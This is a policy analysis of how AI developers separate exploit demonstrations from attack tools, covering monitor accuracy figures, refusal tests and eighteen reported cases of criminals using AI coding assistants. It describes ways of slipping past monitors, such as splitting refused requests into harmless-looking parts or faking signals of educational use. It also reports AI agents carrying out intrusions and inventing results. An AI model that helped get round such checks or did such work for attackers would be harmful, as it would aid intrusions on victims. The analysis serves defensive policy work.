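The feature-based line works against a series of small requests only if the model applies it to the whole program after each change. The model would refuse a small change if it would refuse to write the resulting program from scratch, regardless of the number or order of earlier requests.

If the developer set the limit at 50% reliability, the model would help raise the exploit in the earlier example from 5% to 20%, then 35%, then 50%. It would refuse the next change, which would bring reliability to 65%. The limit would be as arbitrary and hard to apply as any other reliability threshold, but the user couldn't get past it by splitting the work into six requests.

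This test would also apply to code that the user brings along. If someone pasted in a nearly finished weapon and asked for a one-line repair, the model would refuse. The test should cover changes to the code but not explanations of it, because a defender who pasted in the same program would need to know what it did. In an agentic coding environment, the model would have to apply the test to each version before running it, because an agent can make all four improvements in response to a single instruction.

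The settings file is harder to handle. Applying the test only to the program's default behavior would miss the harmful command that the user can add later, but applying it to every command the program could run would rule out almost any demonstration of code execution, including the original stage 3 script. The test is therefore much better at preventing gradual gains in reliability or automation than at keeping a payload harmless.

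It works best for the tester, whose whole program is in one project. The criminal can avoid it by never showing the finished program to a monitored model, but he then has to know which parts to request and make them work together himself. That would stop some novices, unless a model running on their own computer could do this for them.

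## Telling a demonstration from a tool by reading the code

Applying the feature-based line to a whole program assumes that a person or a model can tell from the code which side it falls on. The extreme cases are easy. A crash script with one test address is a demonstration, and a program that encrypts a stranger's files and leaves a ransom note is a weapon. Most exploits people would ask a model to write fall between these, and their code could often be classified either way.

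### Eight signals

The table lists eight things a reader could look for. The strength grades are judgements, not measurements. Concealment, log tampering and command and control all appear in the category that Anthropic prohibits on Claude Fable 5.

| Signal | Suggests a demonstration | Suggests an attack tool | Honest code that looks similar | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | Opens the calculator | Encrypts, steals or destroys data | Ransomware simulators, backup software | Strong if harmful, weak if harmless |
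| Targets | One test machine | An open list of addresses | A hospital group's check of its own servers | Weak |
| Supported versions | One build | Many builds, with settings for each | A penetration tester's exploit | Moderate |
| Concealment | None | Hides from security software | Red-team tools, copy protection | Strong |
| Clean-up of traces | Removes only its own test file | Deletes the target's security logs | Routine deletion of old logs | Strong for security logs, otherwise weak |
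| Operator controls | Runs once and stops | Manages many machines at once | Device-management software | Moderate |
| Safety checks | Asks for confirmation or runs only on a local network | None | Research scripts written in a hurry | Weak |
| Documentation | Explains the flaw and the repair | Explains how to run the program against a target | The manual for any testing tool | Weak |

The strong signals let a reader identify some weapons with fair confidence, but their absence doesn't show that a program is safe. Code that deletes security logs is good evidence that its author expected someone to investigate. Code that leaves the logs alone may still be dangerous, because an attacker can add the deletion later or may not care about being caught.

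The weak signals are also easy to fake. Attackers who know that a classifier treats a confirmation prompt or a note about educational use as signs of a demonstration can ask for both and delete them afterwards. Some safety checks also make an exploit more effective. For example, checking the server's version before sending anything protects a client's machine from a crash, but it also helps an intruder avoid detection.

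### Two programs that mislead the reader

Suppose a tester writes an audit program for a hospital group with 3,000 file-transfer servers. The program exploits the memory flaw, reads addresses from a list, supports twelve versions of the server software and lets the operator pause and resume a run. On each server it creates a small file to prove that its code ran, then deletes the file and records the result.

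A thief writes a six-line script for the flaw in the lookup page. The script contains one address, on his own network, and makes the server return its name. A comment explains the flaw and how to fix it.

The audit program resembles an attack tool in its targets, versions and operator controls. The thief's script resembles a demonstration on nearly every signal, lacking only a safety check, yet he can use it against the hospital by changing the address and the command. A reader relying on these signals would correctly identify the audit program as a capable tool, but would miss that the short script is one too, and could misjudge both authors.

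An expert would probably recognize the script as dangerous from knowing how command injection works, not from any feature in the table. Many flaws that attackers use are as easy to exploit as this one, so a classifier that counted weapon features could often make this mistake.

### Running the code instead

Reading the code is also a poor way to judge reliability, which depends on the target as well as the program. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra spent 29 hours building an exploit chain for a browser. Experts then found that the test build lacked some of the protections in the version people use. Astra needed another 12 hours to make the chain work on the official release. The experts supervised for safety and checked results but could not give the model ideas.

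Researchers who need to know what an exploit can do usually run it. ExploitBench credits each capability only after its grading program has confirmed it. SEC-bench Pro, a benchmark of 183 flaws in JavaScript engines, runs each proof of concept on vulnerable, patched and current versions of the engine. OpenAI found that these runs didn't always establish which flaw the code had triggered, so it had another AI agent review the work.

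An AI developer can't easily run every user's exploit, since that would require a copy of the target and an isolated machine. But in an agentic coding environment, the model often runs the code itself. OpenAI's monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex covers tool calls as well as prompts and outputs, so it could in principle detect that a script had succeeded on twenty versions. That result would be much better evidence of a stage 4 exploit than the code alone. The monitor would miss it if the user copied the script and tested it elsewhere.

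### What OpenAI's monitor caught in February 2026

OpenAI published unusually detailed accuracy figures for both tiers of that monitor, the topic classifier and the reasoning monitor that sorts what the classifier passes on. OpenAI set the classifier to catch at least 90% of cybersecurity content, because anything it misses never reaches the reasoning monitor.

OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard examples, which cybersecurity experts labelled by hand. Some were jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version, and others were borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Recall is the share of dangerous examples that the monitor caught, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct.

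| Material | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

The monitor therefore missed about one dangerous response in nine, and about three of every four responses it flagged were not dangerous. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible.

These figures alone don't determine the monitor's false-alarm rate (the share of harmless responses it flagged), which also depends on what share of the test responses were dangerous. The rate was about 31% if a tenth of them were dangerous and about 70% if a fifth were. It would almost certainly be lower in ordinary traffic, where most harmless conversations are easier to recognize.

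The more serious limitation for the feature-based line is that OpenAI grouped high-risk dual use with harmful actions and tested whether the monitor could separate that group from everything else. A monitor that labelled every calculator exploit a harmful action and every piece of ransomware high-risk dual use would have got the same score as one that labelled them correctly. The results therefore don't show whether the monitor can tell a demonstration from a weapon.

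OpenAI also paid red teamers to look for dangerous content that the monitor should have blocked. In 2,151 hours they filed 279 reports, and OpenAI confirmed 132 of them as misses, or about one for every 16 hours of work. This shows that skilled people could find gaps regularly, but it isn't a miss rate, because the testers were searching for failures. OpenAI used the same combined categories here, so the results don't show how well the monitor separates a PoC from a weapon either.

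### Newer figures for GPT-5.6, Astra and Claude

In its March 2026 system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI described the same taxonomy and two-tier design but gave no recall or precision for the monitor. Its later card for the GPT-5.6 models reports recall for the whole system, again on difficult examples, of 74.9% for prompts, 79.8% for responses and 80.6% overall, but doesn't report precision.

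Recall for responses could have dropped from 88.8% to 79.8% without the monitor getting worse, because the February figure covers only the reasoning monitor and the later one covers both tiers. If a topic classifier sends 90% of dangerous responses to the reasoning monitor, which catches 88.8% of those, the system catches about 80% in all. The test examples also changed, so this is only a possible explanation.

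For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity while it writes. If the activity suggests harmful content, the system pauses the answer until a further check determines whether to block it. This gives the monitor more information than the finished code alone, but OpenAI's published recall doesn't show how much the extra information helps.

The examples in such tests may also be easier than what a determined attacker would send. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request, in every round of its cyber testing of GPT-5.6. It often needed only hours, though OpenAI had given it information that real attackers would not have. OpenAI fixed the reported jailbreaks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. Astra did better in later tests by four private red-teaming organizations, which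 found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI writes that the reasoning monitor used with Astra performs about as well as the one for GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's figures for Claude don't give the false-alarm rate for honest exploit work. The 99% block rate that Anthropic reports for Fable 5's new classifier applies to a single jailbreak technique, so it doesn't measure recall across all dangerous requests. The figure of fewer than 5% of sessions covers biology and chemistry as well as cybersecurity, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, and it counts correct blocks along with mistakes.

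### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 security conversations are harmful. If the monitor caught 88.8% of them, the recall OpenAI reported for responses, and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, it would flag about 89 harmful conversations and 495 harmless ones. Only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

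If h is the share of conversations that are harmful, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, the precision is rh / (rh + f(1 − h)). In the next table, r stays at 88.8% while h and f vary.

| Harmful conversations in 10,000 | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 89 | 495 | 15% |
| 100 | 1% | 89 | 99 | 47% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 89 | 10 | 90% |
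| 10 | 5% | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 10 | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

With 100 harmful conversations and a 5% false-alarm rate, catching all 100 would raise precision only from 15% to 17%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would raise precision to 47%. A monitor for weaponized exploits alone would probably have even lower precision at the same error rates, because requests for them are only some of the harmful ones.

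The harm from false flags depends on what each flag triggers. If it blocks the conversation, the monitor in the first row blocks between five and six honest users for every attacker it stops. If it only adds to an account's record, most of those users may never notice. OpenAI used both approaches with GPT-5.4. It blocked high-risk messages from customers whose data it had agreed not to keep, unless they had joined its trusted-access program. For other customers, it relied on monitoring and later action against accounts.

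### When experts disagree about the label

These calculations assume that each conversation has a correct label. OpenAI had its experts compare their judgements to make them more consistent, but it acknowledges that experts "may disagree on labels in edge cases" even when they share a taxonomy. It doesn't report how often they disagreed.

OpenAI counted a red-team report as a miss only if two expert labellers agreed. In the other 147 reports, the labellers may have disagreed with each other or both thought the red teamer was wrong, and OpenAI doesn't separate the two. It also changed its policies on what counts as high-risk or harmful after the labelling, so some examples might get different labels today.

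Disagreement between experts limits how accurate a classifier can appear. If two experts label 100 borderline scripts and disagree on 15, a classifier that copied one expert perfectly would still make 15 mistakes by the other's standard. Some false flags in OpenAI's hard test may therefore be examples that another expert would have flagged.

Experts would probably disagree even more about the line between a PoC and a weapon, because the profession has no settled definition of either. A developer could probably reduce this disagreement by asking about specific features, such as whether the program deletes logs it didn't create, instead of asking whether it is a weapon. The developer would still have to decide which features justify a refusal.

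### What refusal tests measure

AI developers and researchers have run many tests of whether models refuse malicious security requests and accept legitimate ones. On OpenAI's cyber safety tests, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.978 on examples from real use and 0.987 on synthetic ones. The metric is "not unsafe", so a model that refused everything would presumably score perfectly.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.981 and 0.998 on similar tests. The policy behind these tests lets people use the model to search code for flaws, but restricts long autonomous research and chained attacks on other people's live systems. A high score shows that the model follows this policy, which doesn't separate demonstrations from weapons. OpenAI reports a separate biology score for avoiding unnecessary refusals (0.989 for GPT-5.6 Sol), but its table of cyber results has no equivalent.

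Academic tests have different gaps. In 2025, Brown and colleagues used multiple-choice questions that don't require judging a program. The 2026 study by Campbell and colleagues measured how often models refuse to help authorized defenders, but not whether models can recognize an attacker's exploit.

OpenAI's completion tests come closest because they score PoC creation separately. Under Daybreak Blue, Astra's safeguards clearly treat PoC tasks and advanced requests differently. But the two groups also differ in difficulty, and an exploit chain that ends by opening the calculator is still a demonstration. The scores also depend heavily on how permissive OpenAI makes a model. The Next Web reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the advanced requests, far fewer than its successor.

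None of these tests measures how well a classifier separates a PoC from a weaponized exploit. A test of this could use pairs of programs for the same flaw that differ in only one feature, such as concealment or support for more versions. Several experts would label each program independently, and the researchers would report how often the experts agreed before scoring any classifier. The pairs should include injection flaws as well as memory corruption, since a classifier could do well on long exploits with visible weapon features and still allow the thief's six-line script.

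## What criminals have used AI assistants to build

Supporters of the different rules make different assumptions about what attackers want from a model. Refusing to write any working exploit prevents the most harm if attackers lack exploits, while refusing to add weapon features prevents the most if they lack payloads, disguise and remote control. Since 2025, AI developers and security companies have described enough cases to test these assumptions. Of the 18 cases counted here, five involved a new exploit and eight relied on known flaws or stolen credentials. In at least 11, the AI helped with evasion, persistence or command and control (C2).

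### Extortion and ransomware in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal, whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002, who used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. In one month the campaign may have affected 17 or more organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Claude scanned thousands of remote-access gateways, helped extract passwords inside the victims' networks and sorted the stolen files. It also disguised a known tool so that Windows Defender would not recognize it. It read the victims' financial records to suggest how much to demand, and the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

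Anthropic is the only source for nearly all of this. It doesn't name the victims or report whether anyone paid, and it illustrates the case with simulated notes instead of the originals.

There is some public evidence for a second case, because the criminal, GTG-5004, advertised ransomware on forums from January 2025. The ransomware could encrypt files, delete backup copies and evade EDR. It cost $400, or $800 with a console for managing victims. The seller also offered a $1,200 tool for disguising Windows programs. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written the encryption or evasion code without Claude. Anthropic's report does not identify any victims.

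The same report describes two other cases in less detail. A Russian-speaking developer who understood Windows well still relied on Claude to write malware that evaded analysis and received commands through a Telegram bot. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a site for checking suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code. The malware may already have been in use, or its author may have been checking whether antivirus products recognized it. A Chinese actor used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese targets, adapting exploits for known flaws and guessing passwords, and appears to have broken into major telecommunications companies.

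Anthropic banned the accounts in these cases. It had never permitted people to use Claude to write ransomware, so the failure was in enforcement. Drawing the line elsewhere would not have helped unless the safeguards had recognized what crossed it.

### GTG-1002 and its critics

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations and succeeded at a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude did the rest, which Anthropic estimates was 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

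In one example, Claude scanned a target, found a flaw, wrote an exploit and tested it over one to four hours. A person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. After a break-in, Claude collected passwords, copied databases and created an account through which the group could return. It also made things up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The group relied mostly on open-source testing tools and wrote little software of its own beyond what connected those tools to Claude.

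Security researchers outside Anthropic criticized the evidence. Kevin Beaumont, whose decoy computers had caught the BlueKeep attacks, objected that the report had no indicators of compromise, meaning the internet addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that defenders can look for in their records. The report also names no victims and gives no evidence for the link to the Chinese state. Anthropic bases its estimate of Claude's share on the pace and volume of requests but doesn't show the calculation.

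Anthropic could read the prompts and commands, so its account of what Claude did is probably accurate. Outsiders can't easily check the attribution or the damage. The 80 to 90% figure is also easy to misread, because a person can control an operation by choosing the victims and deciding what to steal while doing very little of the typing.

### Building blocks after a refusal

A user who is refused a malicious program can sometimes still get code for parts of one. In the October 2025 case of the Russian-speaking malware developers, OpenAI says its models refused direct requests for malicious programs, including exploits and keyloggers, which record what someone types. The operator instead got code for smaller tasks, such as running a program from memory, reading the passwords that a browser stores and sending files through a Telegram bot. OpenAI thinks the operator probably combined these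 parts into working malware, but it could not see what happened outside ChatGPT.

OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave the group abilities it could not have gotten from public sources. However, the operator returned to the same code across many conversations, which suggests that the help was useful even if the information was public.

Two other cases follow the same pattern at different levels of skill. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking actor who hid Windows malware in a tool for video-game players and used ChatGPT to debug the malware and set up its command-and-control (C2) servers. OpenAI also describes phishing operators who wanted simple ways to disguise scripts and worked towards basic C2 prototypes. It rated the result as typical of low- to medium-maturity malware.

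### Malware that consults a model

In most cases the attacker uses the model before or during a break-in, but some malware contacts a model on its own while it runs. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes three examples. PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program, requests new code from Google's Gemini. HONESTCUE uses Gemini to disguise code and so evade detection tools that match files against known malware. PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor discovered by the security company ESET, sends Gemini a description of the phone's screen and receives the location to tap. PROMPTSPY has used this method to prevent the phone from closing it.

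Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTSPY, found no apps in its store that contained the malware, and doesn't report any victims. PROMPTSPY is a problem for any rule based on code because Gemini supplies no code. It answers a question about the layout of a screen, which a legitimate automation program might also send. The malware needs a working account, which Google can disable, although PROMPTSPY's operators can send it a new access key when the old one stops working.

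Google also found two programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, in attacks on Ukrainian organizations. Their developers had apparently asked a model for large amounts of code that did nothing, to hide the harmful part. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. A classifier looking for evasion could easily miss such a request, because the requested code has none of the features of a weapon.

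### New exploits in 2026

In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen state-backed groups gain capabilities that fundamentally changed the threat. Three months later it reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit let someone with a valid password skip the second login step on a widely used administration tool. It relied on a mistaken assumption in the tool's logic and involved no memory corruption.

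Google was highly confident that the criminals had used a model, partly because the script included tutorial-style comments and an invented CVSS score. It did not think the model was Gemini. The criminals were planning to attack many organizations at once, but Google alerted the tool's maker, which released a patch, and no harm is known to have followed. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that errors in the criminals' work probably hindered them.

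Anthropic's September 2026 report describes an exploit that did lead to harm. A single French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and tested it on a practice copy. The exploit, which needed no password, created an administrator account and worked on at least four sites. The activist used various methods to break into at least 14 of 42 targets, most of them connected with European politics, and took an estimated 12 to 26 GB of data. Claude also helped build a web shell, and the activist tampered with a victim's backups so that restoring them would bring the infection back.

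Another group in that report, GTG-10007, had Claude study security products around the clock, write exploits and test them on laboratory copies. Its operators were Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group targeted about fifty organizations and tried exploits against government systems in several countries. Anthropic does not report that any of those attempts succeeded, and it attributes the group's hands-on intrusions partly to weak or stolen passwords.

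Later in the year Google found a program called exploit_agent. According to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, it used several models to compare web software before and after a patch, identify what the patch fixed, write an exploit and launch it without human approval. Its operator targeted French media, entertainment and education sites. Anthropic cites this danger when it blocks automatic exploit generation. But RBC-Ukraine's *ШІ перетворює кібератаки на конвеєр* reports that Google also saw more AI-written exploits that did not work, and neither article gives a count of break-ins.

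### Stolen passwords and known flaws

Most of the other cases from 2026 began in familiar ways. Anthropic uses the name GTG-50014 for several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. Most of these affiliates' intrusions started with stolen credentials. One affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for access keys that programmers had left inside. Others broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

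GTG-20006, the suspected Russian espionage group whose agents rebuilt malware after each detection, gained access mainly by tricking people into approving logins. It targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them in Ukraine. The group also attacked hotel guests through hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had described two months earlier, so part of this case has support from outside Anthropic. Anthropic's report lists internet addresses and domains for several operations, which makes it easier to check than its report on GTG-1002.

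A Russian-speaking extortionist, GTG-50020, stole about 26 GB of data from one company and sought at least $1.5 million for it. The extortionist then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, reusing a method that had made an automated testing system reveal its access keys. Anthropic says the goal was to reach an unreleased Claude model and that every attempt failed.

Security companies have reported similar cases from the victims' side. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a break-in on 3 June that the security company Huntress investigated. The intruder logged in with stolen credentials and ran a script that listed the network's users and computers. Huntress concluded from the script's style that a model had written it. The script's title ended in "FULLY FIXED", and it still had a placeholder for the server's name. It contained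 no exploit and no code for disguise or remote control, and a network administrator could have had a legitimate reason to request the same script.

In August, attackers used AI models to test flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers, and to list targets, then attacked hundreds of organizations. Information Age describes the flaws as known, while RBC-Ukraine calls them zero-days but says the mass attack came four days after disclosure. Both could be right if someone had used the flaws before they became public. Google's May report says that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of prompts to analyze published flaws and check whether proof-of-concept exploits for them worked.

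John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers are still mostly targeting known, unfixed problems, but faster and on a larger scale. Anthropic likewise found that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique.

Criminals also buy models from one another. The best-known examples are WormGPT and FraudGPT, which sellers marketed as chatbots without safeguards. Hackread's *OpenAI Finds Growing Exploitation of AI Tools by Foreign Threat Groups* mentions them as established tools, but none of the 18 cases depended on either. Such services probably add access more than ability. RBC-Ukraine reports forum prices of $0.10 to $25 per million tokens for leading and uncensored models, and sellers often supply them through stolen accounts. Buyers can't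 be sure which model they are getting. One reseller that Anthropic tracked offered cheap Claude access, passed the requests to a different model and stole its customers' credentials.

### The cases by stage

The first three rows of the table count each case once, by how the attackers got in. The last two rows count features, so they overlap with the others. The table leaves out the five malware families in Google's May report because little is known about what their authors asked for.

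| What the case involved | Stages | Cases | Which |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new exploit | 3 to 4 | 5 | GTG-1002, GTG-10007, GTG-50029, exploit_agent, the login bypass |
| Only known flaws, stolen credentials or similar methods | No new exploit | 8 | GTG-2002, GTG-20006, GTG-50014, GTG-50020, Vietnam, PaperCut, APT45, the Huntress case |
| No break-in described | 5 to 6 | 5 | GTG-5004, the Russian-speaking developer, the three OpenAI cases |
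| Evasion, persistence or C2 | 6 | 11 | All five in the row above, GTG-1002, GTG-2002, GTG-20006, GTG-50014, GTG-50029, Vietnam |
| Self-spreading code | 7 | 0 | None reported |

Some of these labels are debatable. GTG-1002 counts as a new exploit because Claude found the flaw and wrote the code, though Anthropic doesn't report whether the flaw was already public. GTG-20006 also found weaknesses in camera-streaming services, and counting them would raise the first row to six. The Vietnam case is in the stage 6 row by inference. Anthropic says Claude helped with 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE's framework. The 14 include evasion, persistence and C2, so Claude must have helped with at least one of those three.

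Four of the five new exploits come from reports published in 2026, so the proportions may be changing.

Guru and colleagues studied a much larger sample, 832 banned accounts. Most of these users wanted help with some form of evasion, and two-thirds wanted help developing malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a network. Guru and colleagues don't report how many wanted a new exploit. They found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, as more people used Claude during live intrusions.

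### What developers can't see

AI developers can report only the misuse they catch among their own users, so their reports probably overrepresent careless criminals. The reports also don't cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different points in an operation, so one company's account of a case may be incomplete.

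The sample is narrowed further because not every known case is published. Anthropic says that its September cases are the most notable and novel activity it has found, rather than typical misuse. Guru and colleagues included only the accounts for which they had enough detail to classify the techniques. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts over 40 networks disrupted and reported since February 2024, but that total includes scams and political influence campaigns, so the number involving malicious code is smaller.

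The most important bias for the feature-based line comes from how developers find these users. Someone who asks for ransomware or a way around EDR is much more likely to attract attention than someone who asks for a script that opens the calculator. A thief who got the stage 3 script for the file-transfer server and asked for nothing else would look exactly like a researcher. The high share of cases with stage 6 features therefore partly reflects what monitors look for, as well as what attackers want.

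Safeguards and model ability also affect the count of new exploits. OpenAI's models refused direct requests for exploits, so they were unlikely to write one. The cyber operations in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable or Mythos models. The count may be low because attackers rarely need new exploits, or because they could not yet get good ones.

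Evidence from outside the AI developers helps with some of these problems. Huntress started from a victim's network, and Google examined an attacker's server. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analysed logs of prompts to Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which the security company Cisco Talos had collected from attackers' own machines. Such logs can include requests that no developer flagged and can cover several companies' models. But they are also biased, because they come only from attackers whose machines a security company managed to reach.

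### What the pattern implies for each rule

An early cutoff would have had little effect on the attackers in eight of the 18 cases, who got in without a new exploit. It might have slowed APT45, which wanted to know which public exploits worked. Anthropic writes that the risk from AI is greater across the whole attack than in exploit development. The argument for an early cutoff therefore depends mainly on the cases from 2026 and the expectation that criminals will soon get the abilities that Mythos Preview and Astra have shown in tests.

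The feature-based line fits the older cases better. A model that reliably refused payloads, evasion and C2 would have given the ransomware seller nothing to sell. But it would have allowed much of the work on the new exploits. The activist's WordPress exploit worked by creating an administrator's account, so a demonstration on a practice site would have been almost the same program. The line would also have let exploit_agent turn patches into exploits as long as each test ran a harmless command. The OpenAI case suggests a determined user can get many of the refused features piece by piece.

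Neither rule would have stopped the Huntress script, and a ban on worms would have prevented none of the 18 cases.

The uplift rule is hard to apply because it is unclear what counts as uplift. OpenAI found nothing that its users could not have learned elsewhere, and GTG-1002 used tools that anyone can download. If uplift means new knowledge, a developer could have allowed much of this. Anthropic instead measures uplift by speed, scale and depth. By that standard the help was large, because one activist did work that would once have taken a team.

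None of these attackers had permission, so a rule requiring authorization would have excluded all of them if the checks had worked. Checks can work even when there is no code to examine. In 2024 Anthropic banned two accounts linked to a North Korean malware campaign before either had sent a prompt, and the actor abandoned two more. But attackers in at least three cases used access keys stolen from legitimate customers, and GTG-50029 relied on them for a month. Anthropic's vetting would not have caught a thief using a verified customer's key, and some criminals could meet part of its requirements without lying. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies the affiliate had broken into and extorted. Bug bounty credits can support an application for Red Team Access.
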